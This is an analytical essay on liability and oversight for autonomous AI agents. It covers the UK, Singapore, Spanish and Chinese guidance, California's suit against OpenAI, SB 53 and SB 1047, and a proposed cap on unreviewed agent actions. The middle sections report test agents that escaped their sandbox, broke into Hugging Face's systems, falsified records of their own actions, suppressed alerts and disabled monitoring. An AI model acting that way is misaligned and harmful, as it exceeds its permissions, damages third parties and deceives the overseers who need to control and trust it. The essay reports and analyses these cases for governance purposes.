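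One objection to a sliding scale of liability is that the deployer decides how much control to give up. In both incidents, the people running the agent had chosen or allowed the permissions that made the harm possible. Matthias Artzt and John deVadoss argue in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that legal duties should follow from an organisation's choice to let an agent act without prior review. A sliding scale could also reward neglect, because a user who stopped reading the logs would shift liability towards the developer.

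The comparison with cars also has limits. In Britain, an authorised company is responsible for how a self-driving car drives, and the user-in-charge can't rewrite the car's software. No authorised company is responsible for OpenClaw, and its users can change its personality, its schedule and the model it runs on.

However, developers choose the default settings, and most users never change them, so developers largely decide how much the agent can do unsupervised. Kiro's default was to ask before acting, which counts in the developer's favour. OpenClaw's standard files invited the agent to rewrite its own instructions, which makes it harder for its developers to blame the user for everything that followed.

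A court could ask whether the harm would have happened under the default settings. If so, the developer should bear more of the loss. If the user had removed a safeguard that would have prevented it, the user should bear more. This works only if the defaults are usable. Otherwise, a developer could ship an agent that asks permission for everything, knowing that irritated users will turn the prompts off, and then cite the safe default in court. Anthropic's finding that users approve more than nine in ten permission prompts suggests that many would stop reading them even if they left them on.

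Providers, meanwhile, use contracts to shift losses to their business customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider's updated terms make these customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a clause can settle which of the two companies bears a loss, but third parties who haven't agreed to it can still sue either one. The firm also describes a US Senate bill, announced in October 2026, that would expose both developers and businesses to civil and criminal liability if their agents hacked other people's systems.

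### Official guidance in four countries

Regulators have mostly responded with guidance on existing law. In the UK, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together four regulators, covering competition and consumer protection (the CMA), finance (the FCA), data protection (the ICO) and communications (Ofcom). Their statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), sets out how existing law applies to personal agents. Organisations remain responsible for the agents they deploy (Poultney, 2026). In November the regulators followed up with a letter to ministers (DRCF, 2026).

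Under the letter, companies are expected to meet the legal requirements before launch and to assess later product changes against them, according to Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026). An update that opens a new source of data, allows a new kind of action or reduces human oversight can change which rules apply. For example, an assistant that explains household spending may need financial authorisation once it starts arranging loans. The same reasoning applies to an always-on agent, which may gain permissions one at a time without an obvious relaunch.

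In its statement, the FCA asks financial firms to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have and what real-time controls they need. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that firms should also prepare for customers' agents, for example by working out how to recognise one and what its user has allowed it to do. A bank that did this would find it harder to claim later that it did not know a payment was unexpected.

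The ICO and the CMA recommend that consumers start with limited access and check which actions need approval. Malcolm (2026), in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, also advises users to look for controls over what an agent remembers and to check whether a permission covers one task or is ongoing. The ICO plans to publish fuller guidance in spring 2027.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, gives more operational advice. The Spanish data protection authority's guidance, from February 2026, focuses on personal data, including what an agent stores in its memory. China's main binding rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, cover services to the public and don't mention agents. China's industry ministry warned organisations about insecure OpenClaw installations in February 2026.

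| Country | Approval points | Permissions | Monitoring | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A person approves high-stakes or irreversible actions | Only the tools and data the task needs | Tests before launch and checks afterwards | Voluntary |
| UK | Users should check the approval settings; no general threshold | Start with limited access; reassess when access grows | Financial firms should understand the real-time controls they need | Guidance; the underlying law is binding |
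| Spain | Human oversight, and legal limits on significant automated decisions | Only the personal data the purpose needs | The organisation must be able to show compliance | Guidance; EU data protection law is binding |
| China | None specific to agents in the 2023 rules | The 2026 warning advises strict access controls | Providers must act on illegal content and use | The 2023 rules are binding; the warning is advice |

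None of these documents sets a maximum time or number of actions between human interventions. Singapore's advice comes closest to a usable test, because a company can list its agent's irreversible actions and block them until someone approves them. Companies can ignore the advice without penalty, though a claimant might cite it in court as evidence of what a careful deployer would have done.

The British approach has had some practical effect. When Meta launched its personal agent Muse in the UK in November 2026, the CMA got the company to change its consumer terms, and the ICO secured a voluntary arrangement for monitoring and reporting. Both outcomes depended on a large, identifiable company that wanted to stay on good terms with its regulators.

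A hobbyist who runs free software at home is much harder to reach. EU data protection law exempts purely personal activities, but the EU's Court of Justice held in 2003 that the exemption doesn't cover publishing information about other people on the open internet. An operator in Spain whose agent posted an attack on a named volunteer could therefore be breaking a binding law, but the authority would first have to identify the operator.

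## OpenAI's test agents and the law in California

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on its own computers broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face could find out whom to sue, unlike Scott Shambaugh, who could not do so after an agent attacked him. California sued OpenAI in November, but the state's AI safety law does not expressly require anyone to supervise such a test.

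### Ten weeks from the first note to the shutdown

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI runs such tests in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, with some safeguards switched off to measure the model's full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Most of the activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release, although agents running on the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

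METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says the July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged messages through an internal service not designed for messaging, and about 700 joined the attack. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it on 26 August.

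| 2026 | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Leave notes for one another, then reach the internet | A team at OpenAI notices both in late May |
| 26–27 June | Gain administrator rights over the internal service | Responders trace an alert to the test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overload the service until it fails | OpenAI repairs it and restarts the tests |
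| 8–10 July | Regain internet access and set up a new message board | No response |
| 11–13 July | Break into parts of Hugging Face's systems | No response from OpenAI |
| 16–17 July | Continue to probe OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face announces an intrusion; OpenAI gets in touch as a worried customer |
| 19–20 July | Gain administrator access to an OpenAI computing cluster | An alert leads OpenAI to stop the test and recognise its own role |
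| 21 July | | OpenAI tells the public |

The attack lasted about two and a half days. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face says the agents accessed five customer datasets. There are no reports of injuries.

The alert that led OpenAI to act came eight days after the break-in began, when the attack was already over. The agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network triggered that alert. Without that activity, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out, although Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server.

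The alert of 27 June is more troubling because responders linked it to the test and saw that agents were using the internal service to exchange messages and to get into the network. They could have stopped the run two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand what the messages meant, even after the outage in July. Staff therefore had a stop function but lacked the information they needed to decide whether to use it.

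OpenAI already had much of the missing supervision in place elsewhere. Its automated monitors read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. They covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. Safeguards that block hacking would have hidden what the model could do, so OpenAI had a reason to switch them off, but that reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only reads and raises an alarm.

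People could hardly have monitored the agents unaided. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or nearly ten a minute. If each took 30 seconds to read, five people would have had to read around the clock to keep up with the message board, without checking anything the agents did elsewhere.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitoring with hindsight from this incident, so the next incident will be a fairer test. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all tool-using training and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

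Under that rule, the responders on 27 June would probably have had to stop the test if their alert had counted as severe, because they had confirmed it was real. The rule still depends on someone answering the alert. OpenAI describes fully automatic shutdown as a goal, so a fallback state is not yet guaranteed if no one answers.

METR's inquiry is better evidence for the numbers of agents and messages than for who noticed what. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period under review and could remove non-public information. METR took no payment and says it flagged any important omission. But the inquiry did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's response, so the dates on which staff noticed something come only from OpenAI.

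### The Medicare portal and the reporting clock

Other intrusions took longer to discover, including one involving the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports California's allegation that OpenAI models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. According to the state, OpenAI and third parties identified this and similar incidents only after the attack on Hugging Face. At least 11 days must therefore have passed between the access and its discovery, and possibly many more.

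Such a gap can delay a report for months if the deadline runs from discovery, as it does under the EU AI Act. Suppose an agent copies patient records on 10 June, its developer finds the log entry on 10 September, and the law allows 15 days to report. A report on 25 September would be on time, 107 days after the act. Until then, the patients could have done nothing to protect themselves, and a developer that read its logs less often would have had even longer to report. A reporting deadline therefore needs to be combined with a limit on how long the logs of an unsupervised system may go unread.

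### California's complaint of 16 November

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI engaged in unfair competition, largely by misleading customers and the public about its safeguards. Bonta also asks the court to treat the company's testing as a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights that a whole community shares.

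Neither claim requires proof that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* notes that legislators deliberately wrote it in sweeping language. For the nuisance claim, the state argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, and stresses that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous". Evidence of what OpenAI knew could be important, because in 2017 a California appeal court held paint companies liable for a public nuisance for promoting lead paint for homes while knowing the hazard.

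One objection to the nuisance claim is that a public nuisance has to affect a community or a considerable number of people, and the agents attacked only a few organisations. California answers that any service connected to the internet could be attacked next. The court would have to decide how far a risk that has not yet harmed most people can count as interference with their rights.

The most widely reported allegation is that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK notes that the 80 are cases OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. The total also depends on what counts as losing control, since an agent opening a forbidden web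 page and an agent taking over a server might each count as one case.

OpenAI acknowledges that the monitors were not running and that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. It has not conceded that it knowingly endangered the public or deceived anyone, and no court has found that it did.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state seemed to be singling out the company for a problem that all the leading AI developers have found. He pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also said OpenAI had worked constructively with the attorney general, but the state alleges in its complaint that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

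NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. These incidents help OpenAI argue for industry-wide rules, but they are a weak defence against the claim that its own testing was unsafe.

The state wants court orders to end the alleged practices, repayment of money improperly obtained, surrender of any profits from the violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two defendants would owe a combined $400,000, which is trivial for a company of this size. The penalty could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement to a customer separately.

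The court orders could matter more than the money. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* says the state's suit would force OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure test environments. A judge could then impose a duty to supervise on OpenAI that the legislature has not imposed on all AI companies.

The press does not appear to have covered any later filing by early December. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), published on 23 November, only relays remarks from Bonta's newsletter.

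### What SB 53 requires during testing

The most relevant California statute is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The Act applies to a developer once it starts training such a model, so it can cover a research model that never goes on sale. In contrast, the EU's duties on general-purpose models mainly concern those that a provider puts on the market.

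A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The company must also send summaries of its assessments of this risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

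These duties do not in themselves require supervision, because the company decides what to promise in its framework. An unmonitored test of hacking ability breaks the law if the company promised to monitor every such test, but may be lawful if it made no such promise. It is also unclear whether "internal use" includes evaluating a model as well as putting it to work.

Even a written commitment can be hard to enforce, because the company that wrote it can argue about what it means. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated the Act when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI said it had complied and that the relevant wording in its framework was ambiguous.

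The reporting duty has a narrower trigger than its name suggests. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Act defines such an incident as any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
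- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so it doesn't meet the loss-of-control part of the definition, even though it looks like a clear case of lost control. It also wasn't a catastrophic risk that had materialised, because the Act reserves that term for incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

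Only the deception clause might apply. METR found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained falsified entries. ExploitGym measures hacking, so the exception for tests designed to elicit deception should not apply. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not its security staff, and that small falsifications in a test don't show a greater risk of catastrophe.

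A later discovery fits the clause better. According to the lawsuit, as reported by the Associated Press, OpenAI said in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The state would still have to show a materially greater catastrophic risk.

If the deception clause covered the breach, the 15-day reporting deadline would have fallen on 4 August at the earliest, two weeks after OpenAI told the public. The definition matters more for the 50 or more alleged cases that the company did not disclose. If nobody was hurt and no model deceived its developer, SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report any of them.

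New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the rest of the Act close to SB 53, so the shorter deadline may not help if the incident doesn't qualify as reportable. Illinois' SB 315 also covers frontier developers. If its definition of an incident differs, the same breach could be reportable in one state and not in another.

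### A break-in that no person intended

Computer-crime law may be a poor remedy for this break-in because it generally depends on a person's intent or knowledge. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. California's equivalent, section 502 of the Penal Code, generally requires the person to act knowingly. OpenAI's staff told the agents to attack practice targets, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone told them to attack Hugging Face.

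According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said the models had no malicious intent and were only trying to solve the evaluation problem. That would be a poor defence for a human intruder. A student who breaks into a school to read an exam paper means to enter the building, even if he doesn't want to damage it. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but the attack continued. If a human hacker had written that, a prosecutor could use it as evidence that the hacker knew the access might be unauthorized.

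But these statutes punish people and companies, and a company's intent normally comes from its employees. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI was reckless when it restarted the tests on 7 July after an earlier escape. Under the federal Act, however, recklessly causing damage is a crime only if the access was intentional, and the staff did not choose to carry out an intrusion, though they may have been careless about the risk of one.

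Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, offer a way around the problem in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They argue that courts should hold the people who design, deploy and use software to objective standards, such as reasonable care, rather than look for a state of mind in the software itself. Otherwise, a company could avoid liability for an act by having a program do it instead of an employee.

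Under that approach, a court would ask what a reasonable laboratory would have done with models that could hack, had already escaped once and were taking a test with some safeguards off. California could point out that OpenAI owned suitable monitors and used them elsewhere, so the precaution was available and probably a small burden compared with the harm. OpenAI could reply that the agents combined several previously unknown flaws, which made this attack hard to foresee. The alert of 27 June weakens that reply, because a company can know that another escape is possible without being able to predict its exact route.

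An objective standard also needs a basis, such as industry practice. If every laboratory leaves some tests unmonitored, OpenAI can argue that it followed normal practice. US courts have long been able to reject this defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugs carried such radios, but the appeal court held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

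An objective standard suits civil claims and regulatory penalties better than criminal law. Imprisoning someone for failing to foresee what a program would do would be harsh and might discourage companies from testing dangerous abilities before release. The standard also applies mainly after harm has occurred, as contract and product liability do, so a laboratory that wants to know beforehand how often to check a running test needs a more specific rule.

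### SB 1047's duty to be able to stop

In 2024 California's legislature passed a more specific rule, SB 1047, but it did not become law. Before training one of the most expensive models, a developer would have had to build in a way to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The bill defined this as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of all covered models and derivatives that the developer controlled. The developer's written safety protocol would have had to state the conditions for a full shutdown.

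The bill would also have required developers to "take into account" the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. A developer that stops a model because one customer's agent is out of control might also disable the software another customer uses to dispatch ambulances. The insulin pumps raised the same problem on a smaller scale, since a device that someone depends on can't safely just stop. The bill did not specify how developers should weigh this risk against the danger of leaving the model running.

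Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out large, expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. He warned that it could give the public a false sense of security. OpenAI had opposed the bill and argued that such rules should be federal. Supporters, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, considered it a modest minimum for companies that themselves warned of catastrophic risks. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has no shutdown requirement.

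| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 2027 | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Would a break-in without injuries count? | Only under the deception clause | Probably as under SB 53 | Yes, if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm |
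| Duty to be able to shut down | No | No | Yes, for models the developer controls |

SB 1047's reporting rule might have made more difference than its shutdown duty. The bill counted a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a safety incident if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The first escape in May, or the one in June, might have qualified. To report it to the state, someone at OpenAI would at least have had to work out what the message board meant.

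A shutdown duty alone would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was already able to stop the test but did not know that it should. The weeks after the attack are a better argument for the duty. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all workloads using the experimental model's family by 23 July, but on 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found another version still running and stopped that too. A company that had to prove beforehand that it could stop every copy would need an up-to-date list of where each one was running.

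OpenAI's response also suggests that the definition of a full shutdown was too blunt. The company first stopped one test, then one family of models, and says its customers noticed no interruption. A law could require developers to have that range of options, including halting a single run, so that they don't have to choose between doing nothing and switching off a model that hospitals use.

### Copies the developer doesn't control

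OpenAI's test agents in July ran code on other companies' machines, but the models directing them ran on OpenAI's computers, so the agents stopped when OpenAI stopped the models. Stopping them this way would not have worked if someone else had held a copy of the models.

A trained model is essentially a large file of weights, and anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run it without contacting the developer. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and thieves may take other developers' weights. The developer can switch off its own servers, but it has no connection to a copy running elsewhere, so it can't send that copy a stop command. Whoever controls the computer can also remove a stop function built into the accompanying software.

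Suppose a developer publishes a model and 10,000 people download it. A month later, the developer discovers that agents running on the model tend to break into other systems. It stops its own copies within a minute, which meets SB 1047's definition of a full shutdown, but up to 10,000 other copies keep running. The developer can publish a warning and a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install the new version.

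The shutdown duty was deliberately limited to models under the developer's control. Developers of open models had objected that they could not guarantee to shut down software on other people's computers, so a broader duty would in effect have banned them from publishing weights. Independent researchers can examine and improve open models, which also reduce dependence on a few large companies. But the limit gave the weakest shutdown duty to the developers whose models are hardest to recall.

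SB 1047 would have partly dealt with this by also requiring companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources of customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model. Running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it, so someone with a stolen or downloaded copy could have stayed well below that level or used their own machines. For such copies, the law can only place duties on the developer before it releases the weights, on hardware suppliers, or on whoever runs the copy.

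## A proposed cap on consecutive unreviewed actions

California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act let companies decide how often a person checks a running agent. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), Takayuki Osogami, a researcher at IBM in Tokyo, proposes that regulators enforce a cap on how many actions an agent may take in a row before a person intervenes. Osogami designed the cap to reduce the risk of human extinction and other irreversible global catastrophes, but the same kind of limit could apply to agents that do routine tasks, such as ordering printer paper.

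### Why count actions

The EU AI Act and SB 53 both use training compute, the number of calculations performed to train a model, to decide which models need closer supervision. Osogami accepts that this measure works fairly well for ordinary language models. Their training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its training compute is about 3.6 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

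However, training compute does not measure abilities that an agent gains at run time. An agent can compare thousands of plans before it acts and keep the best one. Two agents that use the same model have the same training compute, even if only one of them searches for an hour before each decision.

Osogami doesn't think a limit on run-time computing would solve this. Several people could run the same agent without knowing about one another, which raises the chance that one copy finds a harmful shortcut. An agent can also save its results for later, so it isn't clear where one run ends. And it can retrain its model on a plan that worked, then repeat the plan with very little computing.

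He also argues that nobody can fully observe the state of the world. Safety researchers often mark certain states as unsafe and design the agent to avoid them. This works in a simulated grid where the program can see every square, but nobody knows which features of the real world would give early warning of a global catastrophe.

Actions are easier to monitor, because designers choose which ones an agent can take and software can record each one. Designers can leave out any action that is dangerous by itself, such as launching a nuclear weapon. The remaining danger is that harmless actions combine into something harmful, and an agent that may take more actions can bring about more outcomes. Osogami therefore wants regulators to limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without review. He doesn't claim that every longer sequence is riskier, and he would keep compute thresholds as part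 of a wider system.

The argument about unobservable states is much weaker for ordinary harm than for extinction. Switching off a power line may be safe on most days but dangerous when the neighbouring line is already down, and an operator can check whether it is. A cap on actions would treat both cases the same. Compute thresholds are also easier to enforce, because a regulator can check the training records once, before release, whereas someone has to verify an action limit wherever the agent runs.

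### The rule and its safety margin

Osogami calls a sequence of actions "acceptable" if it carries a low existential risk and "strongly acceptable" if that risk is very low. In its simplest form, his rule is:

sequences of T actions are acceptable once there is sufficient empirical evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions are strongly acceptable, whatever the initial state of the world

An agent may take up to T actions by itself. If it needs more, it can consult a person and continue under careful supervision.

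The rule requires stronger evidence than the conclusion it gives, so each conclusion is too weak to justify the next. Although the rule looks like a proof by induction, evidence that one action is safe therefore doesn't justify two, then three and eventually a million.

An appendix to the paper explains this with an unknown danger score. A sequence is acceptable if its score is zero or less. Suppose each extra action raises the score by at most one point, and "strongly acceptable" means a score of −1 or less. If every sequence of 100 actions scores −1 or less, no sequence of 101 can score above zero, so the regulator can allow 101. But some of those sequences might score exactly zero, and one more action could take them to +1, so the regulator can't allow 102 until new evidence shows that every sequence of 101 also scores −1 or less.

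Under Osogami's approach, that evidence would come from use. Operators would run agents at the new limit for a while, and the regulator would treat that length as strongly acceptable if nothing went wrong. The public would bear the remaining risk during each trial.

The mathematics, read literally, also has a flaw. Osogami measures the distance between two sequences of actions by the difference in their lengths, and assumes that their danger scores differ by no more than that distance. Two sequences of 100 actions are at distance zero, so they must have the same score, even if one agent filed invoices and the other broke into a bank. A weaker assumption, that one extra action adds at most one point, avoids this problem and still supports the rule. But it requires danger to build up gradually, whereas an intruder might spend ten steps finding a password and do all the damage on the eleventh.

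The regulator would also have to choose how much to raise the limit at each step. In Osogami's example for compute, one step is a tenfold increase, from 10^24 to 10^25 operations, while his simplest rule for actions adds one action at a time. Going from 100 actions to 1,000 would take 900 rounds of evidence at that pace, or 25 rounds if each raised the limit by 10%. Larger steps would need a larger safety margin.

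### What developers would have to file

Osogami suggests that a developer or deployer submit:

- the **action space**, describing everything the agent may do by itself;
- the **autonomy limit**, the longest sequence allowed before a person must intervene, with an explanation of how the developer counts it;
- the **safety evidence** from shorter sequences, such as test results and records of past use.

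A regulator would review the filing and decide whether to allow deployment. An agent that controls machinery would have a different limit from one that mainly writes text. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), autonomous systems already tend to be tested and certified by law one activity at a time, as self-driving cars are. A general-purpose agent has no single activity, so its developer would have to describe a very wide action space or narrow what the agent can do.

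For enforcement, Osogami suggests that the agent could count its own actions and shut itself down at the limit, with penalties for developers who evade the rule. This is probably the weakest part of the plan, because an agent that can escape supervision could also falsify its count, as some of OpenAI's test agents falsified their records. The counter should be in separate software that all the agent's commands must pass through.

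### What clean test runs can prove

Testing "all sequences" is impossible for almost any useful agent. An agent with 20 possible actions can produce about 10 trillion (20^10) sequences of ten actions. A developer who tests 10,000 of these covers about one in a billion, and each additional action multiplies the number of sequences by 20.

The developer could instead test the agent on typical tasks and estimate how often it fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

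upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 / number of clean runs

After 10,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, which still allows 300 failures in a million runs. This may be tolerable if a failure means a misfiled document, but not if it could kill someone.

Lowering the bound to one in a million would take 3 million clean runs. If each took 22 minutes, like the 98-action run described earlier, the tests would need about 125 years of machine time, or 46 days on 1,000 copies. A large company could do that once, but repeating the tests in each of 25 rounds to raise the limit from 100 actions to 1,000 would take more than three years, even if the runs didn't get longer as the limit rose.

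These figures are also reliable only if test tasks resemble real ones. If the developer changes the model or adds a tool, much of the old evidence may no longer apply.

Clean runs also don't show how close the agent came to causing harm. "Strongly acceptable" requires a margin of safety, so a regulator should ask developers to report near misses as well as failures. A developer who counted only harm to outsiders might have recorded OpenAI's test runs of May 2026 as clean, although the agents had already reached the internet.

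### Scripts, helpers and chance encounters

Even an accurate counter may measure the wrong thing. Suppose a shop's agent has a cap of 100 actions and writes a short script that emails all 20,000 customers. Writing the script and starting it are two actions, so the agent has 98 left.

Osogami would let regulators count only actions with an outside effect, such as calls to other software. A counter on the shop's mail server would then stop the script after 100 emails. The counter would record none of them if the agent ran the script on a rented server and sent the emails from there.

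More strictly, he also considers an agent unfit for deployment if its action space is so open-ended that nobody can ensure individual actions are safe. An action space that includes "run any program" probably fails that test. Applied strictly, the test would exclude most coding agents unless their developers replaced the command line with a list of approved tools.

The effect of a cap also depends on what the developer counts as an action. One developer of an AI travel agent might count booking a trip as a single action, while another counts each of the 40 calls its agent makes to airlines and hotels for that trip. With a cap of 100, the first agent could book 100 trips before a review and the second only two. Regulators would need a standard unit for each type of agent before they could compare limits.

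A developer could also split a task among ten agents, each with its own cap of 100, and get 1,000 unreviewed actions. Osogami addresses this with an *action graph*, which links each action to the earlier actions whose results it used. The rule then applies to the whole group of agents. A graph of N actions is acceptable if all graphs of N − 1 actions are strongly acceptable. A central controller can count the group's actions, but agents without one would have to report their actions to each other.

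The action graph prevents a simple evasion but makes the evidence problem worse. Ten actions form 45 pairs, and each pair may or may not be linked, so each of the 10 trillion sequences has about 35 trillion possible patterns of links.

Osogami concedes that he has no solution for agents that work together by chance. Two companies' agents can affect each other without exchanging messages if one reacts to prices that the other has changed, as trading programs did in the crash of May 2010. No single firm's count of unreviewed actions would have shown the combined effect.

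The filing could also go out of date. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines an agent's action space to include the systems it can communicate with. By that definition, an agent can gain new actions after approval when another company connects a new agent to a service the first agent uses.

### Approvals that reset the counter

A count of consecutive actions resets to zero when a person intervenes, so a careless approval can defeat the cap. The illustrative agent, which performs ten actions a minute, would reach a cap of 100 after ten minutes. Reviewing those actions at 30 seconds each would take 50 minutes, while clicking "continue" takes about two seconds. The agent could complete all 4,800 actions in its eight-hour shift with 48 clicks and no review.

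Figures from Anthropic suggest that many users would approve actions without reviewing them. About 62% of Claude Code users have at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. Users approve almost every individual action, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. They evidently read the plans, though they may reject one because they dislike the design rather than because it is dangerous.

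The reset rule suggested earlier for always-on agents, which requires the user to see a list of recent actions, would help here too, especially if the user also saw the agent's planned next steps. Separate software should produce the list, because a summary written by the agent could leave out a dangerous step.

### What a cap would have cost the Bun project

Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used agents to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, July 2026) describes about 50 automated workflows running over 11 days. About 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel at a cost of roughly $165,000, according to The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5*.

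Sumner estimates that a small team would have needed a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he has an interest in presenting the project favourably. But Willison (2026) found signs in July that the new version was already running on millions of devices.

Before the main run, Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three files. During the run, at least two other copies of Claude checked each piece of new code. They saw the changes but not the reasoning behind them, and were told to look for faults. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation took about two days and that the agents then needed about 12 hours to fix some 1,600 compiler errors.

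For most of the 11 days that the agents worked, Sumner monitored the workflows, read their output and changed the instructions when he saw a problem. But he could not have reviewed each change as it arrived, because the agents made 6,502 commits (saved sets of changes), including 695 in the busiest hour, or about one every five seconds.

Suppose each commit took 20 actions, such as reading a file, editing it and checking the result. The project would then have involved about 130,000 actions, and a cap of 100 would have stopped it 1,300 times. If Sumner had spent 15 minutes on each stop, he would have needed 325 hours, more than the 264 hours the whole project took. That is about 41 eight-hour working days, so the port would still have been much faster than a year of work by a team.

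Most of those stops would have achieved little, because the agents were working on separate copies of the code, which Bun's developers could test with about a million automated checks before release. A thorough human review before release would have covered the step where mistakes could reach users.

A cap would also have been a poor defence against an early problem in the project. About two minutes into the main run, agents began disrupting each other's work by using commands that hide or discard unsaved changes. Sumner added an instruction to the workflow not to use those commands. This targeted the dangerous actions without interrupting other work, although an instruction is weaker than software that blocks the commands.

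### Counting actions, time or consequences

The table compares three caps, using the assumptions for the Bun example.

| Cap | When a person must check | If the agent works twice as fast | A way around it | Stops in the Bun example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By count | After 100 actions | Checks come twice as often | Put many actions into one script | About 1,300 |
| By time | After one hour | Twice as many actions pass between checks | Run more agents at once | 264 |
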